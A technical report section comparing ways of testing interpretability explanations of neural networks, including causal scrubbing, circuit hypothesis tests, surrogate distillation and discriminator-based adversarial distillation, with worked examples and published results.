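Causal scrubbing needs a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the explanation, and a map that matches each node of the smaller graph to a part of the network. Each node in the explanation computes a simple feature of the input. The procedure works backward from the output.

1. Draw a reference input from the dataset and note its correct answer.
2. Look at the parts of the network that feed directly into the output. For each part that has a matching node in the explanation, draw another input at random from those that give this node the same value as the reference input.
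3. Treat the newly drawn input as the reference for that part, and repeat step 2 for whatever feeds into it, until nothing is left but the network's inputs.
4. For parts without a matching node, which the explanation treats as unimportant, use activations from a random input.
5. Calculate the output from this mixture of activations and score it against the correct answer from step 1.
6. Repeat with many reference inputs and average the loss.

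If the explanation is right, the average loss should stay close to the original network's. The replacements come from real inputs because the test is whether a part carries relevant information about the current input. Setting the part to zero would instead test whether the network works equally well without it.

Suppose a network receives three dice rolls and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is above 3. Node $A$ checks the first roll, node $B$ checks the second, and node $C$ processes the third, which has no effect on the answer. The correct explanation includes both checks and treats $C$ as unimportant. For the rolls 5, 6, 2, the procedure could take $A$'s activation from the rolls 4, 1, 3, $B$'s from 2, 5, 5, and $C$'s from any rolls. The output is still "yes", and the scrubbed network is right on every input.

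An incorrect explanation might include only the check on the second roll, so that $A$'s activation comes from random rolls. When the second roll is above 3, the network's answer is still right. Otherwise the correct answer depends on the first roll, which has been replaced by a random one, so the network is right half of the time, and its overall accuracy is 75 percent. An explanation with both nodes, but with $A$ checking whether the first roll is even, does only slightly better, at 78 percent. Shuffling the answers between inputs would give 62.5 percent, so the explanation with one check recovers a third of the gap between that baseline and 100 percent.

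A vague explanation can also pass. If the explanation is a single node that stands for the whole network and represents the correct answer, the procedure may only swap the network's output for its output on another input with the same answer. If the network is always right, this swap doesn't reduce its performance. The score is therefore informative only alongside a description of how specific the explanation is.

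### Balanced parentheses

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, tried the method on a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. The model is right on 99.99 percent of random strings. Their earlier work suggested that it reads the string from right to left and checks first that there are as many opening as closing parentheses, and second that the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones at any point. Two attention heads seemed to carry the result of the first check to the output, and a third head seemed to carry the result of the second.

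They put the loss on a scale where the original network (0.0003) scores 100 percent and randomly shuffled outputs (4.30) score 0.

| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads carry the results of the two checks | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The same, but the count also requires an opening parenthesis at the start | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The second row, plus how the network calculates the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
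| The second row, plus how it calculates the other check | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

The method worked as intended in the second row, where a small correction to the explanation raised the score. The remaining rows score lower because each further detail allows more replacements. Chan and colleagues conclude that their broad account held up well but that some details were wrong or missing.

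A poor baseline inflates these percentages. About 26 percent of the strings are balanced, so a predictor that always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26 would have a loss of 0.573, lower than the full explanation's 1.22. With that predictor as the zero point, the full explanation's score would fall from 72 percent to minus 113 percent, and the score of 93 percent would fall to 48 percent. The full explanation is still informative, since its accuracy is 82 percent and always answering "unbalanced" gives 74 percent. Its loss is high because the scrubbed network still assigns high probability to its wrong answers. Chan and colleagues knew that shuffling gives a higher loss than a calibrated guess, and chose it because they wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses.

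### Induction heads

The second test concerned induction, the ability to continue a sequence that has appeared before. If a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", a model that reads "urs" again can predict "ley". In the standard account, an attention head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. A second head, called the induction head, then attends to an earlier token marked with the current token and copies that earlier token to the output.

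*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports tests of this account on a language model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The researchers chose contexts that end in a token where induction often helps. The model's loss on them was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. The scores are shares of this 0.053 difference.

An attention head uses queries, keys and values, and the researchers tested a claim about each. The match between the current position's query and each earlier position's key determines how much the head attends to that position, and the values determine what it copies. According to the standard account, the induction heads' queries and values depend only on the token at their own position, and their keys depend only on the token before it. Testing these claims separately recovered 51 percent of the loss for queries, 79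 percent for keys and 90 percent for values, but testing all three at once recovered only 35 percent.

The researchers then relaxed the explanation in stages. Allowing for every first-layer head's average attention to the current and previous tokens raised the score to 62 percent, and letting queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76 percent. Some first-layer heads also attend to earlier copies of the current token. Running these heads and the previous-token head without replacements raised the score to 91 percent but made the explanation less specific. The final version treated the heads that attend to earlier copies as if they always attended to the current token, and scored 86 percent.

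The 86 percent can't be compared with the parentheses scores because its baseline is much stricter. If the researchers had used shuffled outputs as the baseline here too, and those outputs had a loss of 5, even the standard account would have recovered more than 99 percent.

Some months later, Buck Shlegeris, a coauthor of *Causal scrubbing*, wrote about such scores, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In comments on the paper, Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable available, but said that the poor results had led the team to give up interpretability research.

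### When errors cancel in the average

Another dispute was about whether to use average loss at all. A reader of the original posts imagined a network that has learned to output $\sin x$ but is evaluated on points where the correct answer is always 0. If scrubbing changed the output to $\cos x$, the mean squared error over a full period would still be one half, so the explanation would recover 100 percent of the performance. But the two outputs differ almost everywhere, with a mean squared difference of 1. The reader suggested comparing the scrubbed and original outputs on each input, which also doesn't require correct answers.

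The reply from the authors' side had three parts. First, researchers can choose the measure, so anyone who wants to explain why the network fits a sine curve should measure how far its output is from a sine curve. Second, matching every output would require explaining noise, such as the arbitrary outputs of a network with random weights. Third, matching outputs would not guarantee a correct account of the internals. If three components contribute $\sin x$, $\sin x$ and $-\sin x$, an explanation that keeps only the first matches the network's output exactly but misses the other two.

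The reader's proposal is the better measure of completeness as this report defines it, and the reply concedes that the proposal would let fewer wrong explanations pass. Whether the argument about noise holds depends on the purpose. A researcher can ignore a model's arbitrary quirks when explaining why it performs well, but not when predicting what that particular model will do. The example with three components shows a real weakness, but average loss shares it.

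A critic could make the same comparison as the reader if it received each input with either the original or the scrubbed output. It could learn that one follows a sine and the other a cosine, and its advantage would be close to 1. It needs the inputs because the two sets of outputs have the same distribution over a full period.

A passive critic has an advantage of 0 against the explanation that keeps one of three components. An active critic that removes components from the network would detect that removing the third component doubles the output, an effect the explanation cannot account for.

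Causal scrubbing in its default form also misses this fault. It treats the second and third components as unimportant and takes both activations from the same random input $x'$, so the output is $\sin x + \sin x' - \sin x'$, which is still $\sin x$. The fault appears only if the two activations come from different inputs, and then the mean squared difference from the original output is 1. Chan and colleagues allow either choice. They also suggest adding an active critic to causal scrubbing, an adversary that makes an explanation more specific in whatever way most reduces the scrubbed performance.

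### What each method requires

A passive critic can judge anything that produces outputs, including a lookup table or a distilled model, without access to the target's activations. Causal scrubbing needs that access and an explanation that assigns a role to specific parts of the network. But it can test explanations that cannot be run, because the scrubbed output always comes from the network's own weights. For example, a researcher can test the claim that a head carries only the result of the count without knowing how the head calculates it.

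Scrubbing also depends on the dataset. If, according to the explanation, a part responds to some property, but only one input in the dataset has that property, there is no other input to swap in and the claim goes untested. Scrubbing can also require a lot of computation, because it visits a node once for every path from that node to the output, and the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

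A critic's score bounds the distance between two distributions on any task, whereas a recovered loss has no fixed meaning, as the two baselines show. But a low scrubbing score is evidence against a particular claim about the model's internals, and researchers can identify that claim by testing each one separately, as they did with queries, keys and values.

### Interchange tests and causal abstraction

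Causal scrubbing closely resembles a test from the theory of causal abstraction, which Geiger, Icard and Potts developed for neural networks at Stanford. In this theory, a simple model is a faithful account of a network if corresponding interventions on the two have corresponding effects. The usual intervention is an interchange. Researchers run the network on a base input $b$, but give one part the activation it has on a source input $s$. They do the same in the explanation with the matching node $v$. If $N_v(b,s)$ and $H_v(b,s)$ are the resulting outputs of the network and the explanation, the test is whether

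$$N_v(b,s) = H_v(b,s)$$

for every choice of $b$, $s$ and $v$, and for interchanges at several nodes at once.

Both methods match nodes to parts of the network, replace activations with real ones from other inputs, and check whether the effect matches what the explanation implies. Scrubbing uses only sources that give the node the same value as the original input, $v(s) = v(b)$. The explanation's output then cannot change, and the network's should not. An interchange test also covers swaps that should change the answer. In the dice example, the rolls 5, 2, 2 give "yes". If node $A$ takes its activation from the rolls 1, 6, 4, the correct explanation gives "no", and the network should too.

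Scrubbing can give different inputs to separate copies of the same part, one for each path to the output, so it is not simply a subset of interchange testing. Commenters on *Causal scrubbing* noted that the two methods disagree about some explanations, but were unsure how often this matters. One commenter suggested adding swaps that should change the behavior. The reply was that these swaps might push the network into states it never normally enters, so even a correct explanation could fail.

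A critic that changes corresponding parts of the target and the surrogate is running interchange tests, but it compares the outputs with a classifier instead of checking whether they are equal. This helps when outputs are random.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A circuit is a simpler claim than the explanations that causal scrubbing was designed for, because it specifies which parts of a model matter but not necessarily what each part represents. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) turned three expectations about circuits into statistical tests.

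- **Equivalence.** On a random example, the circuit should be as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse.
- **Independence.** After researchers remove the circuit, the scores of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
- **Minimality.** Removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a connection that researchers added at random.

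Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, the induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and greater-than circuits failed all three tests. The discovered circuits were still far better than random ones.

A small sample makes all three tests easier to pass. The equivalence test can also miss large differences, because a circuit passes if it scores much higher than the model on half of the examples and much lower on the other half. A critic that sees inputs and outputs could detect these differences.

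### How much a circuit depends on the prompts

Algorithms now find most circuits by scoring every connection's importance and keeping the highest-scoring ones. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026), Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied why the results vary so much. They used GPT-2 and Pythia models on three tasks: identifying indirect objects, making greater-than comparisons, and choosing singular or plural verbs.

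The circuit a method finds can depend on which prompts are sampled. From about 10,000 prompts per task, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 and found a circuit with each set. They measured the overlap between every pair of circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number in either. A leading method, EAP-IG, moves the input from one prompt to another in small steps. It scores a connection by multiplying the output's average sensitivity to it over the steps by the total change in its activation. Suppose a connection's activation rises by 1 in the first of two steps, when the sensitivity is 2, and doesn't change in the second, when the sensitivity is 0. The connection has changed the output by 2, but EAP-IG scores it 1. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changed in it, which gives the correct score of 2. CEAP's circuits overlapped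 at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more.

Rewording the prompts was a harder problem. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts that used different sentence templates for the same task. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Circuits also differed between templates in the other models and tasks they tested this way. Wu and colleagues infer that a complete circuit for a whole task may be unattainable, since people can phrase a task in endless ways. The finding doesn't prove that the model uses different algorithms, because two circuits with no shared connections could still carry out the same steps in different places. But a circuit's completeness applies only to the templates in its scope, and a critic trained on one group of templates wouldn't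 reveal what the circuit misses on the other.

Training models to use fewer connections did not clearly help. It increased the overlap between templates, but also the overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may just have been reusing the same few parts for everything.

The third kind of variation comes mostly from the metric. Write $Q$ for how much an output measure, such as the probability of a singular verb minus that of a plural one, changes between two contrasting prompts. The error of a circuit on one pair of prompts is

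$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|.$$

On one pair, this error was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 connections and around 80 for a larger circuit. Such extreme values usually occur when the model's own change is close to zero. If $Q_{\text{model}}$ is 0.01 and $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ is 0.21, the error is 20, although the two differ by only 0.2. Wu and colleagues found that pairs with a small $Q_{\text{model}}$ tended to have larger errors by this formula but smaller actual differences. A critic's raw advantage on a single prompt isn't divided by a quantity like this and can't exceed 1. The normalized score becomes just as unstable when its denominator is small, which happens if the null surrogate is barely easier to detect than a rerun of the target.

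### Whether circuits make the model's mistakes

An explanation of a model should also reproduce its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, September 2026) tested whether circuits do this by splitting prompts into those the model answers correctly and those it gets wrong. For each group, they measured how often a circuit gave the same answer as the model. If the circuit gives the right answer where the model is wrong, that counts as a disagreement.

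On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. The table compares the circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand with circuits from three automatic methods. The researchers replaced activations outside each circuit with averages or with activations from another prompt.

| Circuit | Correct answers matched, averages | Errors matched, averages | Correct answers matched, resampling | Errors matched, resampling |
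|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| ACDC | 97.3% | 11.8% | 91.5% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 99.1% | 41.7% | 97.8% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 98.3% | 11.4% | 93.7% | 17.6% |

With averages, the hand-found circuit kept 96 percent of the model's typical score difference between the two names, so the standard measure barely showed the problem. The three automatic methods were all meant to match the model's full output probabilities, including on prompts where it was wrong, but they also missed most of the errors.

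Circuits may match a model's errors less often than its correct answers partly because errors are rare, but rarity doesn't explain the whole gap. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38 percent of the examples used to find the circuit, yet a circuit with 1 percent of the connections matched 80.3 percent of its correct answers and only 54.4 percent of its errors. Giving errors half of the total weight in one automatic circuit search on the indirect-object task raised the share of matched errors from 9.3 to 37.0 percent, but lowered the share of matched correct answers from 98.7 to 91.0 percent.

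A more serious objection is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and any small disturbance can then change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that were equally close. This removed much of the gap on several sets of science questions. It made little difference on the indirect-object task, where the hand-found circuit still matched 94.9 percent of the correct answers but only 14.8 percent of the errors. The EAP-IG circuit showed no such gap on the docstring task with averages, matching 69.4 percent of errors and 65.6 percent of correct answers.

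Zhang and colleagues then used a greedy search to find what the hand-found circuit was missing, and added 63 outputs of attention heads at particular positions in the sentence. The model made 225 errors on 26,000 new prompts. With the additions, the circuit matched 75.1 percent of these errors, up from 14.2 percent, and 98.9 percent of the correct answers, down from 99.3 percent. Circuits with random additions of the same kind matched at most 41.3 percent of the errors. Biasing the circuit toward the repeated name matched only 20.4 percent, so the added parts seem to carry information about which prompts the model gets wrong.

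Some of that information concerns the object in the sentence. The extended circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of them, it switched to the correct name when the researchers made the added heads read "snack" instead of the real object, such as "bone" in "gave a bone to". This fits what uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso had suspected earlier, that parts outside the circuit respond to the object.

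An average over all prompts would barely show the improvement. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, so its disagreements with the model fell only from 363 to 332 out of 26,000 prompts. The best possible advantage for a passive critic that sees prompts and answers would fall from 0.014 to 0.013 over all prompts, but from 0.86 to 0.25 on the 225 prompts that the model got wrong.

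## Comparison with distillation, and what happens when the surrogate is trained against the critic

A distilled model is a separate model trained to copy the target model's outputs, unlike a circuit, which consists of parts of the target. Most distillation aims to produce a model that takes less compute to run. It yields an explanation only if a person can read the copy, which might be a short decision tree, a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) or a very small network. Researchers run the target on many inputs, fit the copy to the target's outputs instead of the true answers, and measure how well the copy matches the target on new inputs.

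If both systems are deterministic, the best possible advantage for a critic that sees inputs and answers is the share of inputs on which the systems disagree. The critic can be right every time on those inputs but can only guess on the rest. A tree that matches the target on 92 percent of inputs therefore allows an advantage of at most 0.08. Counting disagreements is easier than training a critic, so a critic is useful mainly when the outputs are random or are long texts. For numerical predictions, as for activations, a critic can detect differences too small to matter, so $R^2$, which depends on the size of the errors, is the better measure.

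### Agreement with the model and accuracy on the task

A surrogate can match a network's predictions closely and still predict real outcomes poorly. *Faithful to What?* shows this with data on medical insurance costs. A linear surrogate had an $R^2$ of 0.92 against the network's predictions, but it predicted the true costs less accurately than a linear model trained without the network.

| Model | $R^2$ against true costs |
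|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Linear model fitted to true costs | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate fitted to the network | 0.67 |

The last gap is suspiciously large. In a large sample, the surrogate's extra error of 0.11 could come only from network errors that are a linear function of the inputs. The network's total error is 0.13, so a linear correction would raise its $R^2$ to 0.98. Training rarely leaves so much easily corrected error, so part of the gap probably comes from a small test set or how the surrogate was fitted. The distinction between agreement and accuracy still holds.

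A second test used California house prices. The network and its surrogate were trained on districts in the middle 80 percent of incomes. Their agreement was about 0.65 both in those districts and in the richest tenth. The surrogate's typical error in predicting prices was 0.199 higher than the network's in the middle group but 0.086 lower in the richest tenth. The network predicted prices less accurately in the richest districts, and the surrogate did not reproduce all of its errors, so the surrogate's lower error there does not make it a better explanation of the network.

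Agreement with the network is the right standard for an explanation, since a complete surrogate should share the network's mistakes. Someone who wants to learn about house prices rather than the network should fit a readable model directly to the prices.

### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Agreement also depends on where researchers measure it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to close brackets in strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. To predict the next closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed. They then simplified the second attention layer in three ways. The first method kept only a few dimensions of the queries and keys, the second replaced each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical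 values, and the third made the layer attend to a single position.

On strings with familiar bracket patterns, four dimensions were enough for the simplified model to make nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often differed from it, so anyone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalizes.

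The simplified model with single-position attention failed in the opposite direction. It matched the original closely on new patterns, but it did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time. Anyone using it to predict the original's behavior on those strings would have missed some of the original's failures. A surrogate that matches the original on one kind of unfamiliar input may therefore not match it on another.

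The researchers found similar gaps in larger models trained to complete Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest when the model had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, apparently an induction head, reduced agreement on these names to 75 percent in Java and to as low as 61 percent in the other languages.

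One likely reason is that the first two methods choose what to keep based on familiar inputs. A direction that hardly varies on those inputs looks unimportant, even if the model depends on it on others. A passive critic trained and tested on the same familiar inputs has the same limitation, however accurate it is.

### Agreeing on answers and agreeing on reasons

*Surrogate Fidelity* separates several levels of agreement, though its surrogates are open models that stand in for closed ones and were not trained to copy them. It compares 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families on 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. For each question it records each model's log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no". It then deletes one sentence of the passage at a time and records the change in log-odds, called that sentence's attribution.

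The table gives the squared correlation for the median pair of models, where 1 is perfect agreement. Computing the last three rows requires access to activations, so they cover only five open models.

| What the comparison uses | Median squared correlation |
|---|---|
| Log-odds of the answer | 0.718 |
| Effect of deleting a sentence | 0.451 |
| Effect of deleting a single word | 0.168 |
| Average attention to each sentence | 0.904 |
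| Size of the change in the final activations after a deletion | 0.843 |
| Alignment of that change with the "yes" minus "no" direction | 0.201 |

The models attended to the same sentences, and deleting a sentence changed their final activations by similar amounts but in different directions relative to the answer. One model's attention to a sentence also barely predicted that sentence's effect on another model's answer, with a median squared correlation of 0.002. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that two models reach an answer in the same way.

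The gap between the first two rows does not show that models generally agree on answers more than on reasons. Models agree on log-odds partly because most of them answer correctly, which separates the "yes" questions from the "no" questions in every model. The two correlations were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose true answer is "yes", and 0.407 and 0.429 among "no" questions. Among questions that both models got right, attributions agreed more than log-odds did, with correlations of 0.559 and 0.214 for "yes" questions.

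Correlation also ignores scale. If a surrogate's log-odds were always twice the target's, the squared correlation would be 1. But when the target gave "yes" a probability of 0.73, the surrogate would give it 0.88, and a critic could have an advantage of 0.15 on that question.

Average agreement can hide prompts on which a surrogate explains the target well. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open surrogate for GPT-4o. On the one-third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, Qwen identified the passage sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance and 63 percent by counting shared words. On the other prompts, it did so 47 percent of the time.

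A passive critic sees questions and answers, so it tests only the first kind of agreement. To test attributions, a critic has to delete the same sentence from both systems' inputs and compare how their answers change. This doesn't require access to activations.

### Training a student to fool a discriminator

The methods above fit a surrogate first and test it afterwards. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, November 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which makes a critic part of the training. The researchers wanted a small model, the student, to learn from GPT-5-Chat, a teacher whose probabilities they could not see. In the usual approach, the student learns to predict the teacher's responses word by word but gets no feedback on what it writes itself. GAD provides that feedback through a discriminator,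 a critic whose scores serve as the student's reward.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that scores each response. Both models first train on the teacher's responses for one pass through the data. Training then repeats four steps.

1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them.
3. The student becomes more likely to write the responses that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others.
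4. The discriminator trains on pairs that combine the teacher's response with one of the student's, and learns to score the teacher's higher.

If $D(y_T)$ and $D(y_S)$ are the scores of the teacher's and the student's responses, the discriminator minimizes the average of

$$-\ln\frac{1}{1+e^{-(D(y_T)-D(y_S))}},$$

which is small when the teacher's response scores much higher. The student pushes in the other direction by raising $D(y_S)$.

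Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each test prompt, then grade its own answer and the student's from 1 to 10. The score is the student's grade as a percentage of the two grades' sum, so 50 means equal grades. These are the results for a student with 14 billion parameters on 500 chat prompts.

| Model | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat (teacher) | 51.7 | 329 |
| Student before distillation | 50.0 | 322 |
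| Student after ordinary imitation | 50.6 | 319 |
| Student after GAD | 52.1 | 439 |

By this measure the GAD student is as good as its teacher, but its responses are a third longer. On another set of prompts they averaged 263 tokens, compared with 149 for the teacher's. The student trained by ordinary imitation scored lower, but it matched the teacher's length much more closely and shared more of its short phrases. A quality judge and a critic can therefore rank two surrogates in opposite orders.

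A toy experiment in the same paper suggests another difference that a critic could find. The teacher's output distribution had several peaks, and the student was too simple to reproduce them all. Ordinary imitation spread the student's probability over all the peaks, while GAD concentrated it on the ones it could reproduce. A chat model that has learned only some of the teacher's ways of answering may satisfy a judge on every prompt, but a critic can still distinguish it from the teacher by the kinds of answers it never gives.

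### How well the discriminator can still tell them apart

Ye and colleagues do not report the discriminator's accuracy during training, but a follow-up by Meta researchers does. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) ran GAD on a student with 7 billion parameters and checked the discriminator before each of 748 updates. On average, it scored the teacher's response above the student's in 89.4 percent of pairs. Three judges gave the finished student 49.1, 44.6 and 39.6 on chat prompts, where 50 is parity with a reference answer. So the run produced a student that one judge rated close to parity, even though the discriminator could usually tell the student's responses from the teacher's during training.

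Accuracy on pairs is not the same as accuracy on single responses, because a pair lets the discriminator compare. If $a$ is the accuracy on pairs, the best possible advantage on single responses is at least

$$1-\sqrt{2(1-a)},$$

or about 0.54 here. However, the discriminator had probably trained on many of the same teacher responses in earlier passes through the data. Some of its accuracy may therefore be memory, and the true advantage could be lower.

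The accuracy also fell below one half six times, with a minimum of 0.414, which means the discriminator rated the student's responses as more teacher-like than the teacher's own. This does not mean that the student had caught up. Suppose, for example, that the teacher answers "A" or "B" with equal probability and the student always answers "A". The discriminator learns to label "A" as "student" and "B" as "teacher", and is right 75 percent of the time. If the student then switches to "B", the same discriminator labels all of the student's answers "teacher" and half of the teacher's answers "student", so its accuracy drops to 25 percent. The student is no closer to the teacher than before, and a new discriminator would again be right 75 percent of the time.

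Ma and colleagues reduce such swings by keeping old student outputs. Half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons, which covers about 16 updates. In the example, the discriminator would train on both of the student's answers, so it would be less likely to reward a switch. With the pool, accuracy fell below 50 percent only once and averaged 90.3 percent. The students also scored higher than GAD students in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set, by one to two points on average.

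The pool helps with training but makes the discriminator less suitable for measurement. Ma and colleagues prove that the ideal discriminator's score for a response is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant that depends on the prompt. The ratio is the response's probability under the teacher divided by its probability in the student outputs used for training. If half of those outputs come from earlier versions of the student, the score no longer describes the current one.

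A student's old outputs can even replace the discriminator. In *SODA*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected the student's answers once, before training, and then trained it to prefer the teacher's responses over those answers. This matched or beat the published GAD scores in 15 of 16 comparisons and was about ten times faster. Replacing the collected answers with newer ones during training lowered the scores. A student can therefore score well with a judge without being trained against a critic, but these comparisons don't show whether the SODA or the GAD student would be harder to detect.

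### Misreading an easy separation

A critic's high accuracy shows that it has found a difference, but not that the difference matters or that the critic's scores would help remove it. In *TAD*, Zhu and Wang (2026) trained a robot-control model to imitate a better one at placing objects on a plate, with a discriminator as the critic. In one run, the discriminator's accuracy approached 99.8 percent within a few steps, but the student's success rate went from 26.2 percent at the start to 25.4 percent at the end.

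They then weakened the discriminator by giving it 8 updates per step instead of 100, among other changes. Its accuracy settled at 70 to 80 percent, while the student's success rate stayed at about 26 percent. The drop in accuracy alone might have suggested that the student had improved, when mainly the discriminator had become less thorough. In a later run, the student succeeded 68.8 percent of the time with a discriminator recipe that had produced no gain when the student's learning rate was lower. The runs also differed in other ways, but the lower rate was probably a large part of the earlier problem.

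In the later runs, the discriminator saw only the positions of the robot's eight joints. A student could match those positions perfectly and still leave the object on the table, so low discriminator accuracy would not have shown that the student had learned the task either.

A discriminator can also separate two systems well without identifying the surrogate's worst outputs. Cui, Zhu and colleagues prove in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) that if the average score of a student's responses to a prompt is fixed, the discriminator's loss is lowest when every response gets the same score. In a full GAD run, about 8.5 percent of groups had nearly equal scores by their measure. When scores are that close, small errors in the discriminator can change which response looks best. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) suggests the same explanation for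 GAD's small gains in mathematics, where the student began far from the teacher and was probably easy to recognize. Researchers who want a list of a surrogate's faults should therefore check that the critic's ranking stays similar when they retrain the critic.

### Why the training critic is a poor judge

A critic's score is useful as long as the easiest way to lower it is to resemble the target more closely. Once a surrogate trains against the critic, it can also lower the score by exploiting the critic's errors. Suppose a critic can judge tone and formatting but cannot do arithmetic. The surrogate can bring the critic's advantage to zero by copying the target's style, even if it gets every sum wrong. The regularity lemma describes an extreme case, in which a surrogate consists entirely of corrections from the critics' own tests.

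When Ye and colleagues stopped updating the discriminator, this happened after about 300 steps. The student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens, very unlike the teacher's, because the frozen discriminator scored them highly. With regular updates, they saw no such collapse over thousands of steps. But updates only close the gaps that the discriminator detects, and the finished student still wrote longer responses than its teacher.

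The problem also occurs without a learned discriminator. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) studies student models whose reward comes from the teacher model's scores. In one setting, the teacher gave high scores to rare, badly flawed responses that the student occasionally produced, and training made them common. Excluding those responses from training allowed the student to recover.

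### A fresh critic

The remedy is to judge the finished surrogate with a critic that had no part in its training. Danihelka et al. (2017), in *Comparison of Maximum Likelihood and GAN-based training of Real NVPs*, evaluated image generators with what they called an independent critic. The critic learned to give high scores to real images that the generator had not trained on and low scores to generated ones, and the generator got no feedback from it. They used the same critic architecture and settings in every experiment so that the results were comparable. The critic also exposed overfitting, because it placed the generated images closer to the generator's training images than to new ones.

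*Quantitatively Evaluating GANs With Divergences Proposed for Training* (2018) followed a similar procedure with six kinds of generator. It trained new critics on 10,000 examples, scored the generators on another 10,000, and repeated the comparison with critics of different sizes.

For a surrogate of a language model, the procedure could look like this.

1. Before training begins, set aside inputs that neither the surrogate nor its training critic will see.
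2. Finish the surrogate and stop changing it.
3. Run the target and the surrogate on the reserved inputs, and split the examples into a training part and a test part.
4. Train a critic that does not reuse the training critic's weights. Fix its architecture, number of examples and number of training steps in advance.
5. Repeat the training several times, and report the advantage on the test part along with the noise floor and the null surrogate's result.

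A critic with new weights may still miss the same flaws as the old one if both have the same design. Danihelka and colleagues' adversarially trained generators produced coherent faces, but they gave real faces a lower probability than a uniform distribution would. The generated pixels were too strongly correlated, and the researchers suggest that detecting this might take a more powerful critic. Ma and colleagues found that the final discriminators from two training runs ranked the same responses similarly, with an average rank correlation of 0.80. Both had started from the same weights, so a critic with new weights might agree less.

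A newly trained critic may also give better scores to surrogates that were trained against a similar critic. *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization* (2020) reports that an adversarially trained image generator scored better with newly trained critics than two generators trained in other ways. The paper notes that this may reflect the similarity between the generator's training objective and the test. It would be safer to use at least two critics with different architectures, and to compare the model's and surrogate's probabilities directly where both report them.

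The reserved inputs also become less useful each time they are reused. Suppose researchers build 20 equally good surrogates, test each on 2,000 examples and keep the one that is hardest to detect. Sampling error alone gives each measured advantage a standard deviation of about 0.02, so the lowest of the 20 will typically be about 0.04 below the true value. The chosen surrogate therefore needs another test on new inputs.

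Neither Ye and colleagues nor Ma and colleagues report a test of this kind on their finished students, so it is unclear how easily a fresh critic could detect them.

### What adversarial training may do to readability

A GAD student is an ordinary language model with billions of parameters, and nobody offers it as an explanation. A surrogate that people can read must be much smaller. Suppose the surrogate is a decision tree limited to ten branches, and the target uses bold type in most answers about cooking. A branch that copies this habit could lower the critic's advantage more than one that corrects a rare but serious error. The tree would be no larger, but a reader would learn less from it about what matters. If the size is not fixed, training against a strong critic would probably favor adding many small corrections until nobody could follow the surrogate.

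Adversarial training could also improve an explanation by removing shortcuts that work only on familiar inputs. The closest test with readable surrogates is *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020), which trained linear models and short lists of if-then rules to stay accurate when an adversary shifted the inputs. On data from healthcare, criminal justice and education, these explanations held up much better than those from standard methods for new groups of people, and matched the original model at least as well on familiar data. But the paper's adversary was not a classifier that learned to recognize the surrogate.

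Explanations that mark words also provide some evidence. Liang and colleagues trained their explainer against a learned adversary, and people could still usually work out the classifier's prediction from the marked words. However, a list of marked words cannot run in the model's place.

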